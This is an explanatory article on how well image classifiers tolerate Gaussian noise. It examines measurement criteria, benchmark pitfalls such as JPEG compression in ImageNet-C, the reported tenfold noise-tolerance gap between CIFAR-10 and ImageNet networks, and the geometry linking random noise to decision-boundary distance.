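# How well image classifiers tolerate Gaussian noise, and what data augmentation and training diversity change

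## Gaussian noise, decision boundaries and how noise tolerance is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "space shuttle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many labelled pictures. They are usually judged by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they label correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier performs when the picture gets slightly worse. Cameras add random speckle in low light, and some classifiers give the same label even when the speckle is plainly visible, while others change it when the speckle is too faint to see. Noise tolerance is the strongest noise under which a classifier still mostly keeps its prediction.

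Two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dominate research on the subject. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 used for training. The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, which networks usually receive at 224×224 pixels. In 2019 Yu and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as an ImageNet network, and they attributed the difference to missing data augmentation and poor diversity of training images. Testing that explanation requires some geometry and a careful definition of "tolerated".

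### Pictures as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

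A network computes one score per class for any point in this space and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the answer switches from one class to another. An image's boundary distance is the length of the smallest change, in any direction, that alters the answer.

Gaussian noise moves an image in a random direction by adding to each of its d numbers an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. About two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and σ. The value of σ is meaningful only relative to a pixel scale, which commonly runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to 25.5 steps on the file's scale and σ = 0.01 to about 2.5. Older papers often use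 the file's scale. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, varied σ from 10 to 100, which is roughly 0.04 to 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The square of the noise added to each coordinate averages σ², so the squared length of the whole change averages dσ², and the length is close to σ√d. With thousands of coordinates, large and small draws nearly balance out, and the length varies by only about 0.7σ from one noisy copy to the next, whatever the dimension. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. At σ = 0.1, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 from the original, give or take 0.07, and a noisy ImageNet image is about 39 away, with the same spread.

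An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 picture, so noise with the same σ moves it seven times as far. If σ is ten times larger on ImageNet, the distance is seventy times larger. Neither σ nor distance is inherently the right measure, but anyone comparing the datasets has to specify which they use.

Random noise is also a very inefficient way to reach the decision boundary. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, and the change can be tiny because its direction is chosen. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference using two-dimensional slices through image space. Noise at σ = 0.04 moved one CIFAR-10 test image a distance of 2.22, and the network misclassified only 0.21% of the noisy copies as a frog. A deliberate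 search found an error at distance 0.159, fourteen times closer. Noise tolerance and distance to the boundary are therefore separate quantities, although a formula relates them under a simplifying assumption.

Clipping and rescaling can also make the nominal σ misleading. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so software clips values that the noise pushes outside that range. This hardly matters for faint noise, but at σ = 0.5 the formula gives a length of 194 for ImageNet, and Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, report an average of about 135 after clipping. Most ImageNet networks also rescale their input, dividing by a standard deviation of roughly 0.23. Rusak and colleagues added noise before that step. Noise with the same nominal σ added afterwards would be less than a quarter as strong.

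Resizing an image after adding noise also affects the length of the noise at the network's input. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) added noise to CIFAR-10 images at their native 32×32 pixels and then enlarged them to 224×224. Noise of σ = 0.01 had a length of 2.6 at the input, but would have had a length of 3.9 if added after the enlargement.

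### What training adds

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. The standard alterations are flips, small shifts and crops, which teach the network that these changes don't affect an image's label. Noise augmentation adds Gaussian noise instead. Ford and colleagues added fresh noise to every image in every training batch, with σ drawn at random between zero and a chosen maximum.

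Pretraining means training a network on one large dataset before adapting it to the target task. The adaptation can be slight. Kalita and Singh, for example, froze networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10. They also tested networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. Both kinds are called "CIFAR-10 classifiers", but the first kind's behaviour comes mostly from ImageNet images, which matters when studying the effect of training data. Training diversity is how varied the training images are in content, source and quality. It is distinct from the number of images, so a million frames from one street camera would still have little diversity.

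### Three ways to measure noise tolerance

The simplest measure is accuracy on noisy test images at a fixed σ. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measured this for 1,174 pretrained models, using ImageNet images and noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. The measure is easy to compute and interpret, but it combines a classifier's accuracy on clean images with how much accuracy it loses to noise. Two of the models scored 62.25% and 62.21% under noise, but the first had scored 83.8% on clean images and the second 79.2%, so the first lost 21.6 percentage points and the second 16.9. To account for this, Kim and colleagues compared each model's rank before and after adding noise.

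The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether robustness has improved. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compared networks from AlexNet, an early design, to the later ResNet. Total error on corrupted images fell as the designs improved, but subtracting each network's error on clean images gave results that suggested robustness itself had declined.

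A second measure is the share of predictions, right or wrong, that noise leaves unchanged. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, call this prediction consistency and note that it needs no correct labels, which are often unavailable once a classifier is in use. Kalita and Singh measured it with very faint noise, σ = 0.01, on four pretrained convolutional networks with new final layers. On average, the noise changed 6.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10, about 2% on each of two sets of larger photographs, and 21.9% on retinal scans. The same four networks produced all these figures, so the differences must come from the images, their resolution and the task, not the network design.

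Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same when images are altered, while accuracy is the share that are correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly consistent, however inaccurate it is. One of Kalita and Singh's networks was right on only 63% of retinal scans but kept 91% of its predictions, averaged over six mild alterations, one of which was noise. Accuracy can only fall on images whose prediction changed, so the drop in accuracy never exceeds the share of changed predictions. Kim and colleagues' model, whose accuracy fell from 79.2% to 62.2%, must therefore have changed its prediction on at least 17% of the images. It may have changed many more, since replacing one wrong label with another doesn't affect accuracy.

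Accuracy and consistency can rank the same classifiers in opposite order. Shen and colleagues found that, under Gaussian noise, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a set of patches) had higher accuracy but lower consistency than a convolutional network trained against adversarial examples. The transformer is the better choice for someone who wants correct labels, while the convolutional network is better for a method that checks whether a prediction stays the same when noise is added.

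The third measure, used by Ford and colleagues, is the σ at which the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a given image. It is zero if the network gets the image wrong without noise. Finding this σ takes far more computation, because a thousand noisy copies produce only about ten errors at a 1% rate and the search has to cover several noise levels. But the measure shows how tolerance varies between images, which average accuracy does not. An accuracy of 90% under noise could mean that the network always mislabels a tenth of the images, or that it mislabels every image a tenth of the time. Ford and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, so the errors were not confined to a few hard images.

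The 1% criterion is strict, and other criteria give larger noise tolerances for the same network. Rusak and colleagues drew a single noise pattern per image and increased its strength until the network misclassified the image. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the median length of the noise at that point was 39.0, about the length of noise at σ = 0.1. An image that is misclassified in one noisy copy out of a hundred at some σ will usually be classified correctly on a single draw at that σ, so this figure does not show where the 1% level lies. A statement that a classifier "tolerates σ = 0.1" is incomplete without the criterion used.

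Plotting error against σ across a range of values avoids picking one threshold. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded the squared error of the network's outputs, along with a bound that the error stays under with 95% probability. Squared error rises as the network loses confidence, even before any label changes. But their σ is a multiple of each input's standard deviation in the data, so its values cannot be compared directly with σ on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

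### ImageNet-C and the JPEG problem

Most published figures on noise come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions before they are tested. A common score is a network's total errors over the five severities divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scores 80% for Gaussian noise, which means it makes four fifths as many mistakes as AlexNet. Rusak and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 29% over the five noise levels, compared with 76% on clean images.

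Rusak and colleagues list the five values of σ as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The table shows these values and the two levels from the tenfold comparison, with noise lengths calculated as σ√d before any clipping.

| σ (pixels 0 to 1) | σ (pixels 0 to 255) | Length, CIFAR-10 image | Length, 224×224 image | ImageNet-C severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 | none |
| 0.08 | 20 | 4.4 | 31 | 1 |
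| 0.10 | 26 | 5.5 | 39 | none |
| 0.12 | 31 | 6.7 | 47 | 2 |
| 0.18 | 46 | 10.0 | 70 | 3 |
| 0.26 | 66 | 14.4 | 101 | 4 |
| 0.38 | 97 | 21.1 | 147 | 5 |

Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.08, eight times σ = 0.01, so a classifier could fail under nearly invisible noise and the benchmark would not detect it. Shen and colleagues graded noisy images from 0 to 1 by how much visual information the noise destroys, and found that almost none of ImageNet-C's Gaussian-noise images score below 0.5. When they tested across the whole scale, two ResNet-50s trained partly on artistically restyled pictures swapped places in the ranking.

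A more serious problem is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which slightly alters the noise. People can hardly see the difference, but it strongly affects some networks. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, with noise augmentation and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise in the computer's memory, with no compression afterwards, but 10% on the published files. The network recognised one noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression, but classified it as a submarine afterwards.

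This is enough to change a conclusion about augmentation. Averaged over the five severities, noise augmentation raised Inception v3's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, a gain of 27 points. On the published files, the gain was under 4 points, from 36.6% to 40.3%. Networks trained with noise can still do well on the published files, however. Rusak and colleagues measured 67% on them for a ResNet-50 tuned on noisy images, with half of each training batch left clean. They changed both the network and the training recipe, so it is unclear which change removed the problem.

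*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested most corruptions twice because of this discrepancy, once in memory and once from the published files. CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, avoids the problem because its images are distributed as uncompressed arrays. The noise scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, since only the ImageNet-C scores include the effect of compression.

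## The tenfold gap between a CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet classifier

The tenfold figure comes from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, in which Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) detect adversarial examples by adding Gaussian noise to an image and checking how much the network's output changes. They expected the output to change little for natural images, but on CIFAR-10 they had to use very faint noise because their VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, "could only tolerate" σ = 0.01. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, tolerated σ = 0.1. They attributed the lower tolerance on CIFAR-10 to "lack of data augmentation and poor diversity of training samples".

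They offer no further evidence for this explanation, and did not train a second VGG-19 with more augmentation or more varied pictures to see whether its tolerance rose. They still state the claim for models trained on CIFAR-10 in general. In the same passage, they also argue from theory that CIFAR-10 images should lie comparatively far from the decision boundary because the images have fewer dimensions.

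If Yu and colleagues are right, better training could bring a CIFAR-10 network's noise tolerance close to the ImageNet network's, but if the gap comes from image size, more varied 32×32 images may not help much.

### How Yu and colleagues chose the two values

In their supplement, Yu and colleagues treat σ as a detector setting. They chose 0.1 for ImageNet and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 so that noise would leave predictions on real images "minimally affected". They don't say what share of predictions can change and still count as minimal, or plot predictions against σ.

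Both values are powers of ten, which suggests a coarse search, though the supplement doesn't list the values tested. If only powers of ten were tested, the VGG-19 would have passed at 0.01 and failed at 0.1, so its real limit could be anywhere between those values. The ResNet-101's limit could likewise be anywhere between 0.1 and 1, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to nearly 100.

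The meaning of "predictions" is also unclear here. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities for the clean picture and those for the noisy one, so the total runs from 0 (no change) to 2. If noise lowers the top class from 0.9 to 0.6 and a single other class gains the 0.3, the total is 0.6 although the label stays the same. A σ that keeps this total small is therefore a stricter limit than one that only preserves labels. Yu and colleagues also found that the VGG-19's probabilities on clean images were saturated, meaning very close to 0 or 1. Saturation hides the early effects of noise, so it should make a network look more tolerant by this measure and can't explain the low value.

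The pixel scale is easier to establish, because Yu and colleagues give pixel values from 0 to 1 and define the noise as added to the picture, which puts σ on the same scale. They don't say whether they added it before or after rescaling the input, though other researchers do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise first and then divide by the dataset's standard deviation, about 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.23 for ImageNet. *ConwayNet* (2026) scales pixels to 0–1, adds noise, clips the result, rounds it to one of 256 levels, and then rescales it.

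If Yu and colleagues added their noise after rescaling, the real noise levels would be about 0.023 for ImageNet and 0.002 for CIFAR-10. The ratio would hardly change, to about 11, if they rescaled and added noise in the same order for both networks, but it would change a lot if the order differed.

There is some reason to doubt the σ = 0.1 figure. At about that noise level, the ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Rusak and colleagues misclassified half of the images, up from about 24% without noise. ResNet-101 may do somewhat better, but it is unlikely to be "minimally affected" by noise that makes ResNet-50 misclassify at least another quarter of the images. Either Yu and colleagues used the phrase loosely or their noise was weaker than the nominal value, as it would be after rescaling.

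### What differed between the two networks

| | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 |
| Origin | trained by Yu and colleagues, with dropout | ready-made, from the PyTorch software library |
| Picture size | 32×32 | usually 224×224 |
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | about 1,280 |
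| Content | ten kinds of animal and vehicle | a thousand kinds of object, animal and scene |
| Augmentation | not stated | not stated |
| σ tolerated | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Dropout, in the second row, randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

A single pair of networks cannot show which of these differences produced the gap. Separating their effects requires changing one at a time, for instance by training the same network on the same pictures with and without augmentation.

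Another problem with the augmentation half of the explanation is that augmentation is part of the training recipe, not the dataset. Cohen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with the same random flips and crops. The VGG-19 may have been trained without augmentation, but Yu and colleagues don't say so outside the explanation itself. It's also unclear what kind of augmentation they meant. Training on noisy images would plausibly teach a network to ignore noise, but it isn't obvious that flips and crops would, since they add no noise.

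The effect of training diversity is confounded with that of dataset size. ImageNet's training images are more varied than CIFAR-10's, with a hundred times as many classes, and there are 26 times as many of them. However, CIFAR-10 has about four times as many images per class.

The number of classes should make the ImageNet network less tolerant of noise than the CIFAR-10 network. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so a picture has more wrong classes it could easily be mistaken for than it has with CIFAR-10's ten. The other differences have to outweigh this effect.

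Yu and colleagues also ran their detector on ImageNet with an Inception v3, and they list a single σ of 0.1 for ImageNet. That value apparently worked well enough for both the Inception v3 and the ResNet-101, which is weak evidence that it isn't peculiar to the ResNet-101 but no evidence about the VGG-19.

### Resolution as a rival explanation

Image size is the most promising alternative explanation for the gap, because we can calculate how it would affect the noise. If each pixel in a 2×2 block receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the sum of the four noise values has variance 4σ². Their average is a quarter of the sum, so its variance is 4σ²/16 = σ²/4 and its standard deviation is σ/2. Averaging the block therefore halves the noise, but it does much less damage to the picture, since neighbouring pixels mostly show the same thing.

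Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a hummingbird under noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to make out at 224×224 pixels and hard to make out at 56×56. They also prove an exact version. Start with any classifier for small pictures, and build a classifier for pictures twice as wide and twice as tall by averaging each 2×2 block and passing the result to the small classifier. On the large picture with noise 2σ, the new classifier gives each label exactly as often as the small classifier does on the averaged picture with noise σ. (Cohen and colleagues work with unclipped noise.)

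Averaging larger blocks of n×n pixels likewise divides the noise by n. Going from 224 to 32 pixels takes blocks of 7×7, which reduces noise of σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.014. Yu and colleagues' VGG-19 tolerated σ = 0.01. The tenfold gap therefore shrinks to a factor of 1.4, which a criterion as loose as "minimally affected" could easily produce.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If a step that averages 7×7 blocks were added before the VGG-19, the combined classifier would, by Yu and colleagues' figure, tolerate σ = 0.07 on 224×224 pictures. That is seven times the VGG-19's tolerance without that step, with no new augmentation or training images.

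In terms of distance, averaging shrinks the gap from a factor of seventy to the same 1.4. The noise in the averaged picture has a length of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the CIFAR-10 picture. Averaging removes the differences between pixels in the same block, which account for about 98% of the noise's squared length before averaging.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes a classifier built to average, whereas a trained network has to learn to average and may not. ResNet-101 learned from clean photographs, which have no noise to remove and in which fine detail such as fur or fabric helps to tell classes apart. A network that relies on such detail can't average it away without losing accuracy. Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that at moderately high σ, noisy pictures are so unlike natural ones that a network trained on clean pictures has never seen anything similar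 and won't necessarily learn to label them correctly. Larger pictures therefore offer an advantage of a factor of 7, but a trained network may use all of it, part of it or none.

Cohen and colleagues' experiments give a rough check on how much of it a network uses. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with noise augmentation at the same σ they used for testing. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the network gave the right label on more than half of its noisy copies.

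| σ in training and testing | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 44% |

If larger pictures gave the full sevenfold advantage, the ImageNet network at σ = 0.84 should lose no more accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.12. The CIFAR-10 network scored 83%, so it lost at most 17 points. At σ = 0.84 the ImageNet network would score between 44% and 57%, which is 19 to 32 points below the 76% that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets on clean images. So the advantage looks smaller than sevenfold. The comparison is loose because a thousand classes are harder to tell apart than ten and because Cohen and colleagues used only 500 ImageNet pictures. Kim and colleagues' 1,174 pretrained models allow a more direct test of whether networks with larger inputs tolerate more noise.

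In the table, a network trained for the task still labels 83% of the 32×32 pictures correctly at twelve times the VGG-19's limit of σ = 0.01. This also rules out a stronger version of the resolution argument, in which pictures that small don't contain enough information to survive more noise than 0.01.

### Other measurements on CIFAR-10

The value of 0.01 also looks low next to an earlier measurement. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used random changes as the weakest of several attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG. The attack shifted each colour value by a random whole number between −8 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, each equally likely. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3%.

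This noise is uniform, but its strength is easy to convert to a Gaussian σ. Whole numbers drawn evenly from −8 to 8 have a standard deviation of 4.9, or 0.019 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the noise changes a picture as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.019 would. Since a network combines many pixels, the exact distribution at each pixel should matter little. The table gives the accuracies for all three strengths that Song and colleagues tried.

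| Largest shift (0 to 255) | Standard deviation (0 to 1) | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 92% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 92% | 89% |
| 8 | 0.019 | 87% | 88% |
| 16 | 0.037 | 76% | 80% |

A close relative of Yu and colleagues' VGG-19 lost one point of accuracy at almost twice the noise they gave as the limit for their network. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because accuracy can hold steady while probabilities shift, and Yu and colleagues may have wanted almost no change of any kind. But judged by accuracy, these CIFAR-10 networks tolerate noise of about 0.02 to 0.03, not 0.01.

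If the same criterion applied to both datasets, the gap would be roughly a factor of two. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost at least 26 points of accuracy at σ = 0.1 on ImageNet. Song and colleagues' ResNet lost 16 points at σ = 0.037 on CIFAR-10, and if its accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would have lost 26 points at about 0.05. If the ImageNet loss was larger than 26 points, the factor is smaller. This estimate is crude, because the networks and test procedures differ and the CIFAR-10 figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a good part of the tenfold gap comes from how Yu and colleagues set σ.

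Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gap, unless ResNets behave very differently on large pictures. In Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the VGG lost 9 points at the strongest noise and the ResNet lost 16, whereas the VGG was the less tolerant network in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Song and colleagues attribute their VGG's greater robustness to its dropout layers, although they didn't test a VGG without them. Yu and colleagues' VGG-19 also used dropout.

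The same paper includes a second dataset, Fashion MNIST, whose 28×28 greyscale images of clothing are even smaller, with 784 numbers each. Under random shifts of up to 25, a standard deviation of 0.058, the VGG's accuracy fell from 92% to 87% and the ResNet's from 93% to 71%. Shirts and shoes on a plain background are easier to recognise than CIFAR-10's animals, which may be why the VGG lost so little accuracy. Still, the VGG kept most of its accuracy at nearly six times the noise that Yu and colleagues' VGG-19 tolerated, on pictures with about a quarter as many numbers, so low resolution alone doesn't make a network fragile.

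Any comparison of noise tolerance between the datasets has to match σ, because the severity levels in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are only ranks. Both benchmarks include Gaussian noise at five severities. Severity 3 means σ = 0.18 on ImageNet-C, but it need not mean the same on CIFAR-10-C, where Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, number the altered copies of the 10,000 test images from 1 to 5. The range of σ also varies in other studies. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) tests CIFAR-10 networks from σ = 0 to 0.1, which barely overlaps with ImageNet-C's range of 0.08 to 0.38. *ConwayNet* has nine levels of Gaussian noise, the five from ImageNet-C and four stronger ones up to σ = 1.20. A CIFAR-10 network with a good score "under Gaussian noise" may therefore have faced less noise than the ImageNet network it is compared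 with.

### A classifier that is accurate and fails under noise

In their explanation, Yu and colleagues assume that the training images and how they were augmented determine noise tolerance. Song and colleagues show that the training images alone can't determine it, by constructing a classifier that is accurate on clean images and nearly useless on noisy ones.

The construction uses a PixelCNN trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. This network estimates how probable an image is by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. Its score, in bits per dimension, is higher for less probable images. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5, but 9,874 did after random shifts of up to 8. The new classifier returns the ResNet's label if the score is below 4.5 and otherwise picks one of the ten labels at random.

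Its accuracy follows from simple arithmetic. On clean images, 98.25% pass the check and the ResNet gets about 92% of those right, while a random label is right one time in ten for the rest, which comes to 90.6%. On noisy images only 1.26% pass, and the accuracy is 11.0%, barely better than guessing. The ordinary ResNet scored 92.0% and 87.3% on the same two sets. (These are estimates, because they assume that the ResNet is equally accurate on the pictures that pass and on those that don't.)

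One example is enough to show that neither the dataset nor the clean accuracy determines how a classifier handles noisy pictures. Both parts of this classifier learned from the same clean pictures as the ResNet, and its clean accuracy is within 1.4 points of the ResNet's. It is an artificial example, since nobody would build it except to prove a point and training doesn't produce anything like it. Song and colleagues also write that robustness to random noise is "not a property granted by the dataset".

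They suggest that it comes from the inductive bias of ordinary networks, which is the tendency of a network's design and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. If so, more varied photographs would raise noise tolerance only if they pushed the network towards a different solution, such as one that relies less on fine detail. Noise augmentation acts more directly, because it penalises the network for misclassifying noisy pictures.

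## What theory says about noise and distance to the decision boundary

How much noise a network tolerates around an image depends on where the decision boundary lies and how it curves. If the boundary is flat, noise tolerance and distance to the boundary determine each other, and the formula relating them is easy to derive. Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so the formula needs to be tested on trained networks.

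### The half-space formula

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, like a plane in ordinary space, and the network misclassifies everything beyond it. This is called the "half-space model" because the misclassified images fill half of image space. The shortest path from the image to the boundary has length D and meets the boundary at a right angle. Its direction is given by d numbers, u₁ to u_d, whose squares add up to 1.

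Gaussian noise adds ε₁ to the first pixel value, ε₂ to the second, and so on, which moves the picture towards the boundary by u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + u_dε_d. Each term is a normal draw with variance uᵢ²σ², and the variances of independent draws add, so the total variance is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ². The movement towards the boundary is therefore normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The rest of the noise, which makes up nearly all of its length, moves the picture parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the label.

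The network makes an error when this one draw exceeds D. The probability is Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Setting this equal to the error rate μ and solving for D gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes D positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away from the clean image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the boundary. For a 224×224 image with the same error rate, the boundary is still 0.23 away, but typical noisy copies are about 39 away, 167 times as far.

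Lowering the error rate under a given noise level increases the distance to the decision boundary only slowly. The distance is 1.28σ for an error rate of 10%, 2.33σ for 1%, 3.09σ for 0.1% and 4.75σ for one in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be at a distance of more than 5. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 is almost imperceptible.

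### Why random noise has to be √d times longer

In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard compare an image's distance to the decision boundary with how far it can move in a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, the distance in a random direction is about √d times the distance to the boundary. This is because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so moving one unit brings the image only about 1/√d closer to it. √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for 224×224 RGB images.

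The factor of √d is a very rough estimate, because some random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. For a single flat boundary, the theorem guarantees only that the factor lies between 0.3√d and 33√d with 90% probability.

For Gaussian noise, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves tighter bounds on how long the noise must be for a given share of noisy copies to change label. For a share of 1%, the noise must be between 0.33√d and 1.10√d times as long as the distance to the boundary. The half-space formula gives 0.43√d, because the noise length is σ√d and the boundary distance is 2.33σ.

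Both papers extend their results to curved boundaries, provided that the curvature is slight. The noise moves a picture roughly √d·D parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about dD²/2R. For this departure to be small compared with D, R must be much larger than dD/2. With D = 0.23 on ImageNet, dD/2 is about 17,000, while the two most distant points in the space of 224×224 pictures are only 388 apart.

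Fawzi and colleagues' proof is stricter still, requiring R to be at least 5d times the boundary distance. They drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of trained networks instead of measuring R, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundaries were nearly straight in these slices, except where the boundaries of two classes meet. The curvature in some slices satisfied a weaker version of the condition. That version covers the best change within a random set of d/1000 directions, but not a change in a single random direction.

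Franceschi and colleagues make a weaker assumption. The boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to the image than D and one slightly farther, for as far out as the noise reaches, though a few exceptions are allowed. If the planes are 10% closer and 10% farther, the bounds widen by 10% each way.

Curvature also matters less for random noise than these conditions suggest. Noise spreads over all directions, so the effects of the boundary bending towards the image in some directions and away from it in others partly cancel. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly for CIFAR-10 networks, using 50 test images. They found both kinds of bend at every boundary point they examined. The boundary also curved less within randomly chosen sets of directions than within sets chosen to reach it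 over a short distance.

The √d rule agrees well with experiments, though neither paper tests it on ordinary Gaussian noise in every pixel. For 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues picked m random directions and searched for the smallest combination of them that changed the label. Theory predicts that its length is √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With m equal to a hundredth of d, the predicted factor is 10, and they found averages of 11 for a small CIFAR-10 network and 10.4 for a VGG-19 on ImageNet. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as an attacker who can use any direction.

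Franceschi and colleagues used noise drawn evenly from a ball and from other shapes. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and the same constant closely predicted the noise tolerance of a VGG-19 on ImageNet. For noise from an ordinary ball, at an error rate of 1.5%, the fitted constant gives 0.51√d, compared with 0.46√d from the half-space formula. They also added Gaussian noise to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 images and mostly found ratios between ½√d and 2√d, as predicted. Images with many white pixels sometimes exceeded the upper limit. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise confined to them does not point in a random direction relative to the boundary.

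### A stable label close to the boundary

As the worked example shows, an image can keep its label under strong random noise and still lie very close to a decision boundary. The rate at which random noise changes the label is therefore a poor measure of safety from an attacker, unless it accounts for the length of the noise.

Tabacof and Valle made an early measurement of this contrast in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). They took 25 ImageNet photographs that OverFeat, a 2013 network, classified correctly, and made five adversarial versions of each, aimed at five different wrong labels. The adversarial changes were practically invisible, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then added Gaussian noise to the originals, 100 times at each strength, with a standard deviation up to 5.7 times that of the adversarial change. The originals showed "remarkable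 robustness". The adversarial versions were less stable, but the noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change before they all lost their wrong labels.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each image they attacked successfully, they measured the length of the attack and tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. Each CIFAR-10 network separated only two classes, while the ready-made ImageNet networks separated all 1,000. Attacks succeeded on 90% of the CIFAR-10 images and on 94% and 97% of the ImageNet images. The table shows how many of these vulnerable images changed label under at least one random change.

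| Length of random change | CIFAR-10, two classes | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 times the attack | 0.2% | – | – |
| up to 5 times | 2.6% | – | – |
| up to 10 times | 41% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change of fixed length crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as d grows. This is consistent with the half-space formula, which doesn't contain d because it holds σ fixed instead of the length. If the change is k times as long as the boundary distance D, then σ is kD/√d and the error rate is Φ(−√d/k), which falls very fast as d grows.

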